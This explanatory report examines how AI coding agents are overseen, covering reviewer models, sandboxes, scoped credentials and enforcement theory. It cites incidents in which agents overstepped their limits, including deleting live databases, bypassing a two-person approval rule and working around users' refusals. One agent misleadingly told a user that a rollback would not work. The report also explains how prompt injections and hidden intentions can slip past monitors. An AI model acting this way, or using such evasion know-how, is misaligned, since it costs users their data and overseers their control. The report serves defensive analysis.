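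Anthropic also tried giving the model other combinations of inputs. The model did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and tool results, possibly because the longer record gave the agent's own framing more influence. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic therefore kept the user's messages so that the model could recognise consent, and accepted that it would miss more harmful actions.

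Withholding tool results from the reviewing model also has a drawback. If a user asks an agent to cancel a job and the agent picks job "abc123", the reviewing model can't check whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up.

### Danger without consent

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. The first consisted of tool calls by its staff's agents. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained synthetic attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

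| Test | Number of actions | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a model to notice.

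In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, after a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project's code), the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The reviewing model classified the force-push as destructive but accepted the user's general request as permission. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewing model's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

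The rules in the November documentation are stricter. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers only one action. Anthropic's August results don't include a new miss rate for real overeager actions, so it isn't clear how much the problem has shrunk.

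A user's instructions still strongly influence what auto mode allows. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded access different defences leave open, had Claude Code propose a series of test calls. Auto mode allowed every call when the instructions were in the user's message. To get verdicts on the calls themselves, the researchers had to move the instructions to the system prompt, the background text that an operator gives a model.

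Independent tests of vague requests gave much worse results than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests such as "clean up my stale job for ticket 4812", in simulated systems where the right targets were alongside similar ones belonging to someone else. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that affected a wrong target (81%). Counting only the actions that its model reviewed, it missed 70% of the wrong ones and blocked 32% of the right ones. Tasks ended safely and successfully 32.8% of the time with auto mode and 29.7% of the time with no review.

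Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things, since Ji's team built every task to be ambiguous. The model may also have lacked the information it needed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran three products on the same tasks and found that 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output, so no reviewer could have worked out those rules.

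A cautious reviewer could still have blocked the actions. According to Anthropic, auto mode's monitor is instructed to treat anything the agent decides by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who says "the stale jobs" hasn't said whose jobs, so the agent has to guess. Under that instruction, the monitor should have blocked actions based on the guess, but it usually didn't.

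### Auto mode in real sessions

For its August article, Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

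These are shares of flagged sessions, so we can't tell which mode is safer without knowing how often each mode's sessions get flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual ones, 63 of which would contain serious harm. If it also flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look much safer. But if it flagged 3,000, perhaps because agents in auto mode run for longer, 72 would, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

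Another problem is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so users who follow that advice will use manual approval where mistakes do the most damage. Some of the extra harm in manual sessions may therefore come from the work rather than the reviewer. The tester study avoids both problems by giving people and auto mode the same commands, which makes it the better evidence despite its artificial setting.

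Two other tests in the August article used deliberate attacks. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set it had withheld. The improvement came mainly from giving the model more context, such as whether a code repository was public.

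The other test, by Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no monitor, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the result mostly reflects the agents' own resistance. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before he accepted the result. Later the same month, an outside researcher demonstrated an attack that worked against auto mode in most of a small number of attempts, Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

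### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex requires approval only for actions that need to leave the sandbox. These include network access that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to a new website. With Auto-review switched on, a second agent decides whether to approve them instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this changes the reviewer but gives the agent no new permissions.

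In the example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, and people faced 3 interruptions instead of 720.

The example shows how much interruption Auto-review removes but not how accurate the reviewer was, because nobody reports how many of the 7 denied actions were harmful or whether any of the 713 approved ones were. OpenAI's usability measure has a similar limit. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, but if users approve almost everything, their approval is poor evidence that a request was harmless.

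OpenAI measured safety mostly with synthetic cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Recall is the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches, or one minus the miss rate.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, with deletion and data tampering included | 90.2% |
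| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

OpenAI says that most of the extra misses in the third row were actions the reviewer let through because it judged them not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The last row uses a looser standard than the others, since it counts a success if the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in a sequence. The 90.3% for overeager actions isn't comparable to auto mode's 83%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real.

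Trajectory Labs also tested Codex. Its attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. That reduction of about 70% is much smaller than 99.3% recall might suggest. Some of the successful attacks may never have reached the reviewer, because they didn't need to cross the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic paid for this test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

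Unlike auto mode's reviewing model, Auto-review's reviewer can read the results of the agent's tools, and it occasionally runs read-only checks of its own. Access to tool results made a large difference in an experiment by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in which several models judged whether an agent was allowed to cancel certain computing jobs. The commands contained only job numbers, while the owners' names appeared in earlier tool results. Even with the user's limits spelled out, the models missed 60% of the wrong cancellations when they couldn't read those results, and 4% when they could. But attackers also plant instructions in tool results, so a reviewer that reads them is easier to mislead.

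Auto mode's mistakes came from inferring consent that the user hadn't given, but Auto-review approved some actions even when it rated their authorisation as low. Auto-review rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with explicit limits, it correctly rated 76 out-of-scope actions as having little authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the action was small or reversible.

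Auto-review can't help people who turn it off. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. This happened most often when Codex had full access, with no sandbox or Auto-review. Either one might have stopped the deletion, and the sandbox could have done so without recognising it as a mistake.

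### What AI reviewers leave to people and permissions

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can examine each command in far more detail than a person would. This avoids approval fatigue for the actions it reviews, but both products exempt large groups of actions. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. Of these, 51 affected a wrong target, and all went through. For example, when an agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly.

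This gap was probably larger in the test than in most work, because the simulated systems kept their records in the project folder. In a normal project, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from a company's cloud storage. But some teams control live systems through files in a project, and for them the exemption covers much more than ordinary coding.

An agent may also look for another way to do what was blocked. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent continue by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Both companies now instruct a blocked agent not to work around the decision. OpenAI also interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. These limits help stop an agent that keeps trying, but they return the decision to the user, who may approve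 the next request out of habit.

Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves, which is in some tension with how badly its testers did. A person checking one planned change to a live database may do much better than someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the day, but none of these studies tested that kind of review. Auto mode could make it more common by taking over the routine prompts, though the results from Yan's AI-model group suggest that people don't automatically use the attention they save.

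Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Some agents in the experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues overstepped less often than others, and if this is partly because they consulted the user, discouraging questions leaves the monitor with more overeager actions to catch.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running its tests. The download command looks like normal setup, but the program it fetches steals every file it can reach. Willison doubts any version of auto mode could stop this, and he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

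OpenAI gives users similar advice for when too many ordinary actions need review. It tells them to "fix the boundary first", for example by adding one specific folder to the sandbox or allowing one exact test command. Broad rules would also reduce the number of reviews, but they would remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to guard.

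## Which harms can an attentive monitor still fail to stop?

A tighter boundary leaves the reviewer with fewer requests, but some harms would get through even if a good reviewer judged every request carefully. An agent can finish the damage before anyone responds to an alert, or cause it by a route the reviewer doesn't check. Some rules can't be enforced by watching an agent's actions, however good the monitor is. An attacker can also search for cases the monitor gets wrong.

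### A database gone in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database.

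To do this it needed an access token for Railway, which hosted the database, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. A single request deleted the volume, which held both live data and the backups Railway kept. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than its job required.

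An alert could not have prevented the deletion, because someone would have had to read it, understand it and cut off the agent within nine seconds. Crane reacted quickly by normal standards, contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The deletion was also a single request, so an engineer could not have stepped in partway through.

Security teams are often much slower than Crane was. When an intruder attacked Railway itself in October 2026, engineers became aware of it six and a half hours after the first exploit, according to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) in *Incident Report*. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, an analyst cut off the hijacked server almost three and a half hours after the first alert. These are only two cases, but both delays lasted more than a thousand times as long as the PocketOS deletion.

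A quick response can still limit damage that builds up gradually. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim rests on a Reddit post that is no longer online. If the claim is accurate and the files were deleted at a steady rate, stopping the agent after a minute would have saved about 20,000 files.

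A blocking monitor avoids this race because the action waits for the monitor's decision. No such monitor held up the PocketOS request. Railway's programming interface (API) required no confirmation, and the rules against destructive actions were text in the agent's instructions. The case is therefore evidence against relying on alerts and written rules, but not against having a reviewer decide before the action runs.

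### How long an action stays reversible

A late alert is still useful if someone can reverse the action. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used an older part of the API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too.

An alerting monitor can prevent a permanent loss if someone notices the alert and responds while the action can still be undone. Crane's ten minutes would have been well within a 48-hour limit. A team that doesn't read alerts at weekends could still miss that deadline. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the team is 16 hours too late to undo it.

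PocketOS did get its data back, because Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. But reaching someone who could restore the data took far longer than restoring it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer about whether recovery was possible. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes both sides as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once Crane and the chief executive were in contact.

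In the meantime, people arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Restoring a database doesn't undo the disruption caused while it was missing.

The agent may also give users wrong information about what can be undone. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's database despite being told to freeze all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent first told the founder that a rollback would not work, which appears to have been misleading. A user who believed such an answer might give up on recoverable data.

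Other actions can't be undone. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, nobody can make the stranger forget it. The intruder at Railway decrypted some of the variables (stored settings, often including passwords and keys) of up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. Replacing a stolen key prevents later misuse but can't reverse what the thief has already done with it.

The guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) recommends human approval before actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. Requiring approval keeps the action from finishing before anyone can intervene, but it still depends on the person reading the request.

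### Actions that never reach the monitor

A blocking monitor can only stop actions that pass through it. OpenAI's Auto-review receives requests to leave the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer "never sees". The model could also write a request that looks harmless. They therefore advise adding other checks, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

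An honest mistake can get through in the same way. For example, an agent editing a settings file in its project folder might enter the address of the live database instead of the test one. The edit stays inside the sandbox, so nobody reviews it. Later the agent asks to run the usual test script, which begins by emptying the database at that address. The reviewer approves the command as routine unless it happens to open the settings file and notice the mistake.

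Even when a monitor sees an action, it may lack the facts needed to judge it. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, which didn't show whether the data was live. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but a reviewer who received only the command would also have had to guess what the deletion would affect. A cautious reviewer could still have blocked it because nobody had asked for a deletion.

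Railway had even less information to judge the request by. Abdelwahab explains that it received a valid token and treated the request like one from any automated script. Most of its safeguards were in the website and the command-line program that people normally use, and the agent's direct request bypassed them.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Amazon. The company's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Even attentive approvers couldn't have rejected the change, because it never reached them.

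Wang and colleagues analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and identified 12 types of failure. Each type occurred both when users took part in every step and when agents worked more independently. The researchers conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the model. Public reports can't show how common these failures are, since journalists are more likely to cover dramatic ones.

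ASD's ACSC warns that tools may act outside the area an organisation monitors, and that agents may start sub-agents their operators don't know about. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. These actions are logged under a trusted agent's name, so they look legitimate. Recording more detail would help investigators, but the ACSC notes that agents' logs are already long and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find.

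### Rules that no monitor can enforce exactly

A monitor that receives every action and can stop any of them still can't enforce some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved this for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule, including firewalls and reference monitors. Such a mechanism can observe what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

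Schneider showed that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. This is a term from computer science, with no special connection to AI safety, for rules that meet three conditions:

1. Each run of the program obeys or breaks the rule on its own, regardless of what other runs are possible.
2. If a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

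To state the last two conditions compactly, let P(s) mean that run s obeys the rule, and let s[..i] be the first i steps of s. The second condition is that if P(t) is false for a finite run t, then P is false for every run that begins with t. The third is that if P(s) is false, there is some i for which P(s[..i]) is false.

The conditions follow from how a monitor works. It sees only one run, so it can't apply a rule that compares several. It can't allow a violation that the program might make up for later, because the program might stop first. To stop a bad run, it has to act at a particular step.

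"Never delete a customer record" is a safety property because a run breaks it at the first deletion. "Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" isn't a safety property because, however long a customer has waited, the service could still arrive at the next step, so the rule is never definitely broken. After a payment, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver. Likewise, if an agent that is supposed to renew a security certificate before it expires does nothing, stopping the agent won't get the certificate renewed.

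Adding a deadline makes the violation definite, but a monitor may still be unable to prevent it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can refuse the login. But since it can't stop the clock, it can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three minutes.

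A ban on information flow fails the first condition. Suppose two versions of the ticket agent each read a confidential note on whether a customer plans to leave, then post the status of the customer's ticket on a public page.

| Confidential note | Version A posts | Version B posts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer is leaving | "closed" | "closed" |
| Customer is staying | "closed" | "open" |

Version A always posts the same word, so it reveals nothing about the note, while version B reveals the note's contents to anyone who knows how it works. But when the customer is leaving, both versions take the same steps, reading the note and posting "closed". A monitor watching this run can't allow version A and block version B, because they differ only in what they would have posted if the customer had been staying.

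Blocking some runs can even create a leak. A third version might choose between "open" and "closed" at random, which reveals nothing. If a monitor blocked every run that posted "closed" for a staying customer or "open" for a leaving one, the remaining posts would reveal exactly what the note says. Blocking runs can't cause a violation of a safety property, however.

A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file and, once it has, stop the program at its first attempt to send. This rule is a safety property, and it would stop version B.

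It would also stop version A, as well as any agent that reads a ticket to answer the customer. A company could block less legitimate work by applying the rule only to confidential records and messages to outsiders, but then someone has to label the records correctly. Schneider adds that the definition of "send" must include every way of getting a message out, some of which may be obscure.

Permission checks are subject to the same limit, so the theorem doesn't show that they are better than monitors. Closing the network, for example, prevents leaks only by blocking harmless messages too. The theorem is about exact enforcement, which means stopping every violation without stopping any run that obeys the rule. An AI reviewer can fall short of that and still catch most suspicious messages, so the theorem doesn't determine how many leaks a monitor will catch.

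The theorem doesn't cover methods that use more information than a single run provides, such as analysing a program before running it or rewriting the program. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* identifies which rules rewriting can enforce and corrects parts of the earlier account of monitors. Analysis and rewriting are much harder to apply to an agent, because a language model's choices don't come from readable code. A developer could test the agent on pairs of records that differ only in the confidential note, which would expose version B, but no finite set of tests covers every record and message.

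### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The miss rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report are averages over fixed sets of test cases. If a monitor catches everything except one kind of harmful action, and that kind makes up 1% of the harmful actions in a test, its measured miss rate is 1%, but it will miss every attack by someone who uses only that kind. Anyone who can keep trying different inputs can look for the ones a monitor misses.

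Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Human and automated testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. OpenAI is working on fixes but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide certainty.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why certainty is hard to achieve. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a form that should contain only data. Developers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no such separation to enforce.

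David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and warns against products that claim to "stop" it. David C advises assuming that an attacker could use any tool the model can, and limiting the harm with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. OpenAI has also written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025).

Developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses before others do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for exploits in the company's browser agent. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. In a browser, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without extra safeguards, and 1.4% succeeded with the newest ones. Anthropic wrote that even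 a 1% success rate is a "meaningful risk".

Newer models are better at resisting planted instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, and it could be higher in practice because attackers don't choose at random. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These tests measure the agent's own resistance, so they don't directly show how often a separate monitor would miss a harmful action.

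Repeated attempts can also help the defender. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. A monitor that would miss the final attempt might catch an earlier one, if someone investigates the alarm.

### Do more layers help?

One reply to all these limits is that nobody should rely on a single monitor. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. With three, it's 0.1%. More generally:

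share missed by both = first monitor's miss rate × second monitor's miss rate on what the first one missed

A second monitor can miss a much higher share of the harmful actions that the first monitor missed than of harmful actions in general. Suppose that 8 out of 100 harmful actions look harmless given the information both monitors receive, for example because the command contains only an unexplained ID. Both monitors miss all 8, and each also misses 2 of the other 92 at random. Each monitor alone misses 10% of the harmful actions, and the two together still miss slightly more than 8% on average. A third monitor with the same information would barely reduce that.

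Anthropic's study of dangerous commands shows the same effect with a person and a model. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Some commands were evidently harder for both the testers and auto mode to recognise as dangerous.

Two language models may share even more weaknesses. Auto-review uses a separate Codex agent as its reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this separation matters because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task, while the reviewer only has to judge the request. That should help stop overeager actions. But if both agents run on the same or closely related models, they are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge and misread the same situations. Using another company's model may reduce this overlap, but every current language model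 has the weakness that David C describes.

A monitor that shares the agent's context can fail when the agent does, because a web page with planted instructions can mislead both.

Rule-based monitors combine more predictably. Schneider showed that several of them running together enforce all their rules, whether or not their errors are independent. But the combined rule is still a safety property, so adding more monitors doesn't make it possible to enforce a ban on information flow exactly.

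ASD's ACSC recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. The logs can reveal an action that an agent left out of its report. The guidance also suggests requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents is worth less if they all run on the same model and read the same messages.

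Crane complained that two safeguards, Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own rules, had failed at once at PocketOS. Both were instructions to the same model, so it isn't surprising that they failed together. The regular backups disappeared from view along with the database because one request deleted the volume and everything attached to it. Railway restored the data from copies at a different site, which the agent's request hadn't destroyed.

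## What do structural constraints prevent, and what do they cost?

If Crane's token had covered only web domains, as Crane intended, Railway would have rejected the PocketOS deletion, and nobody would have had to recognise the request as a mistake or respond within nine seconds. Other structural constraints also make certain actions fail. They take effort to set up and block some legitimate work, and capable models have got past some of them.

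### Files and the network

Suppose a coding agent installs a software package, and an attacker has planted a command in the package's instructions to send the user's SSH key to an outside server. An SSH key is a file that lets whoever holds it log in to other machines. A sandbox can stop this by making the key unreadable (file isolation) or the server unreachable (network isolation).

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox in Claude Code, explains why a sandbox needs both network and filesystem isolation. An agent under an attacker's control can send out any file it can read if the network is open. If only the network is closed, the agent can alter system files to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

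The operating system enforces both limits, so they cover every script and program that the agent's shell commands start. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved sites. If the agent tries to reach a new site, the user gets a prompt.

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026 sandboxed shell commands could by default write only in the project folder but could read nearly everything on the computer. In the example, the agent could read the SSH key, and only the network limit would stop it from sending the key elsewhere. The proxy checks a site's name but not what the agent sends there. If the user has approved a site where anyone can post, such as GitHub, the agent could post the key there. To stop the agent from reading the key, the user has to add a rule that blocks access to it.

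In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, because Claude Code no longer had to ask before running commands inside the sandbox. People might also answer the remaining prompts better, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after a long run of prompts. The 84% figure doesn't measure prevented harm, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people or commands it covers.

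### Credentials with less power and a shorter life

Once an agent can connect to GitHub, a network limit can't distinguish a useful upload from a harmful one, but a narrower credential can. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a substitute that works only with a separate proxy. The proxy checks that any code the agent uploads is going to the branch (a separate line of work) chosen for the session, then attaches the real token and forwards the request. If the agent tries to overwrite the project's main branch, the proxy rejects the upload. If a program steals the substitute, GitHub itself won't accept it.

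Credentials can also expire, so a thief who finds a half-hour credential in yesterday's log files can't use it. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent gets extra access on a lease and returns to a small baseline when the lease ends or the agent gives the access back.

Giving a token a short lifetime does much less to stop the agent that holds it. At PocketOS, a token that expired after half an hour would have been just as dangerous if it could still delete volumes.

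Expiry also does not remove what the agent has already read. If the ticket agent reads a confidential note at 9:00 and loses access at 9:30, the note may still be in its context at 10:00, when it writes to a customer. Under the proposal, a session that has seen sensitive data therefore counts as holding that data until someone discards its context.

### Allowlists for tools and arguments

An allowlist can restrict both the tools an agent may use and the arguments it gives them. OpenAI (2026) describes rules that let its staff's coding agents run certain commands outside the sandbox without approval. One rule for kubectl, a program for managing software across many servers, covers only the subcommands "get", "describe" and "logs", which display information. It doesn't cover a kubectl command that deletes a running service, but a rule that named only the program would have.

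The same idea works for other tools. If an email tool accepts only the company's own addresses, the agent can't send a customer list to a stranger, even if planted text persuades it to try, but it also can't reply to customers.

Even read-only access carries risk, because logs can contain passwords and customer data, and an agent that can also send messages could pass them on. OpenAI therefore combines its command rules with network limits. Its agents can reach expected sites, need approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't connect to Pastebin, where anyone can post text publicly. Their web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages.

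### Policies for a single task

Fixed allowlists have to cover every task an agent may get. Progent and AC4A, two systems for controlling agents' tool calls, can set narrower limits for each task.

Progent checks each tool call against a policy that states which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. A developer can write the policy, or a language model can write one from the user's request and revise it as the task proceeds. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the customer who opened ticket 4812. The policy might start by allowing the agent to read that ticket and issue one refund. Once the ticketing system returns the customer's number, Progent can narrow the policy to block refunds to anyone else. Parkinson and colleagues note that Progent narrows its policy automatically but needs approval to expand it.

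AC4A (Access Control for Agents) fixes an agent's permissions at the start of the task. It arranges an application's contents as a tree. In a calendar, for example, a year contains months and a month contains days. An assistant that has to book a dentist's appointment in June might get permission to read June and add one entry. If it then tries to read the rest of the year, the request fails. But if the dentist has no free slots until July, the assistant can't book the appointment, because nobody foresaw that it would need access to July.

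Both systems enforce their rules as strictly as an operating system enforces a sandbox's, but when a model writes the rules, they can be wrong. If the model gives the refund agent permission to delete customers, the system will allow the deletions. A sandbox can be misconfigured too, but a person can check its configuration once and reuse it for months. When a model writes a new policy for every task, there is little time for anyone to check it.

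A policy can also be too narrow. Suppose a task needs six permissions and the model includes each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. About 11% of tasks would then lack at least one permission. In those tasks, the agent has to stop or ask for more access, so the user sees permission prompts again.

A model that writes a policy still has two advantages over a model that judges every action. First, it can write the policy before the agent reads any web page or ticket, so planted text can't influence the original policy (later revisions are more exposed). Second, repeated attempts don't help an agent against a fixed policy. If the policy wrongly includes a permission in 5% of tasks, an agent that keeps trying to misuse it succeeds in 5% of tasks. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt would have a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20.

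### Permitted actions that combine into a leak

An agent that answers customers' questions may need to read the customer database and send email. Those two permissions are also enough to leak the database. Checking either one alone doesn't reveal a leak, because both actions are normal for this agent.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that some rules must therefore take account of an agent's path, meaning the steps it has taken so far. They write a rule as a function:

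π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity, P is its path, s\* is its proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record covering all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. An ordinary permission uses only A and the type of action. For email, it returns 0 if the agent may send it and 1 if it may not, whether the agent has just read a public help page or the whole customer database.

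Their rule against leaks also uses the path. Suppose a company labels its data from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive). When an agent tries to send something outside the company, the rule calculates a score by dividing the highest level the agent has read by 4. The score is 0 if the agent has read only public pages and 0.75 if the highest level it has read is 3. The company decides what happens at each score. For example, it could require a person's approval for anything above 0.5.

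Enforcing some rules also requires the shared record. In another of their examples, a bank must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent and receives its answer. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a record covering both would show that the advisory agent now holds information from both sides.

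These rules run while the agent works, but they don't need a language model's judgment. Kaptein and colleagues require that the same inputs always give the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. For most rules, the system can keep a few facts up to date, such as the highest sensitivity level so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole history at every step. Schneider described this kind of mechanism for a ban on sending messages after reading a file, so the limits in his theorem apply here too.

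A company can prevent an agent from reading a record and emailing it elsewhere by withholding either the database permission or the email permission. Kaptein and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that no access restriction can enforce a rule about earlier steps. But ordinary permissions can't let the agent read a record and answer its owner while preventing it from sending the record elsewhere.

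A rule based on the path can also be crude. The leak rule tracks what the agent has read, not what it is sending, so it gives the same score to an email containing the entire level-3 record and to one containing only "Thank you for your message".

The scores also need care when several rules apply. Kaptein and colleagues combine them like this:

chance of breaking at least one rule = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

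Two rules that each give a score of 0.5 produce a combined score of 0.75, which is correct if the rules are independent. If both react to the same customer record, the true figure could be as low as 0.5, and the company would block more work than it intended. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet reported how many leaks it would stop or how much work it would delay.

Parkinson and colleagues deal with combinations by making them progressively harder to acquire. One of their rules forbids a session from having all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The cost of extra access rises as the session gets closer to the full set:

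cost multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination already held)

The cost multiplier is 1 with none of the three, 1.5 with one, and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third. The agent can see these multipliers when it plans, so it could choose a route that never needs the third. The proposal acknowledges that whether agents would use this information sensibly is an open question.

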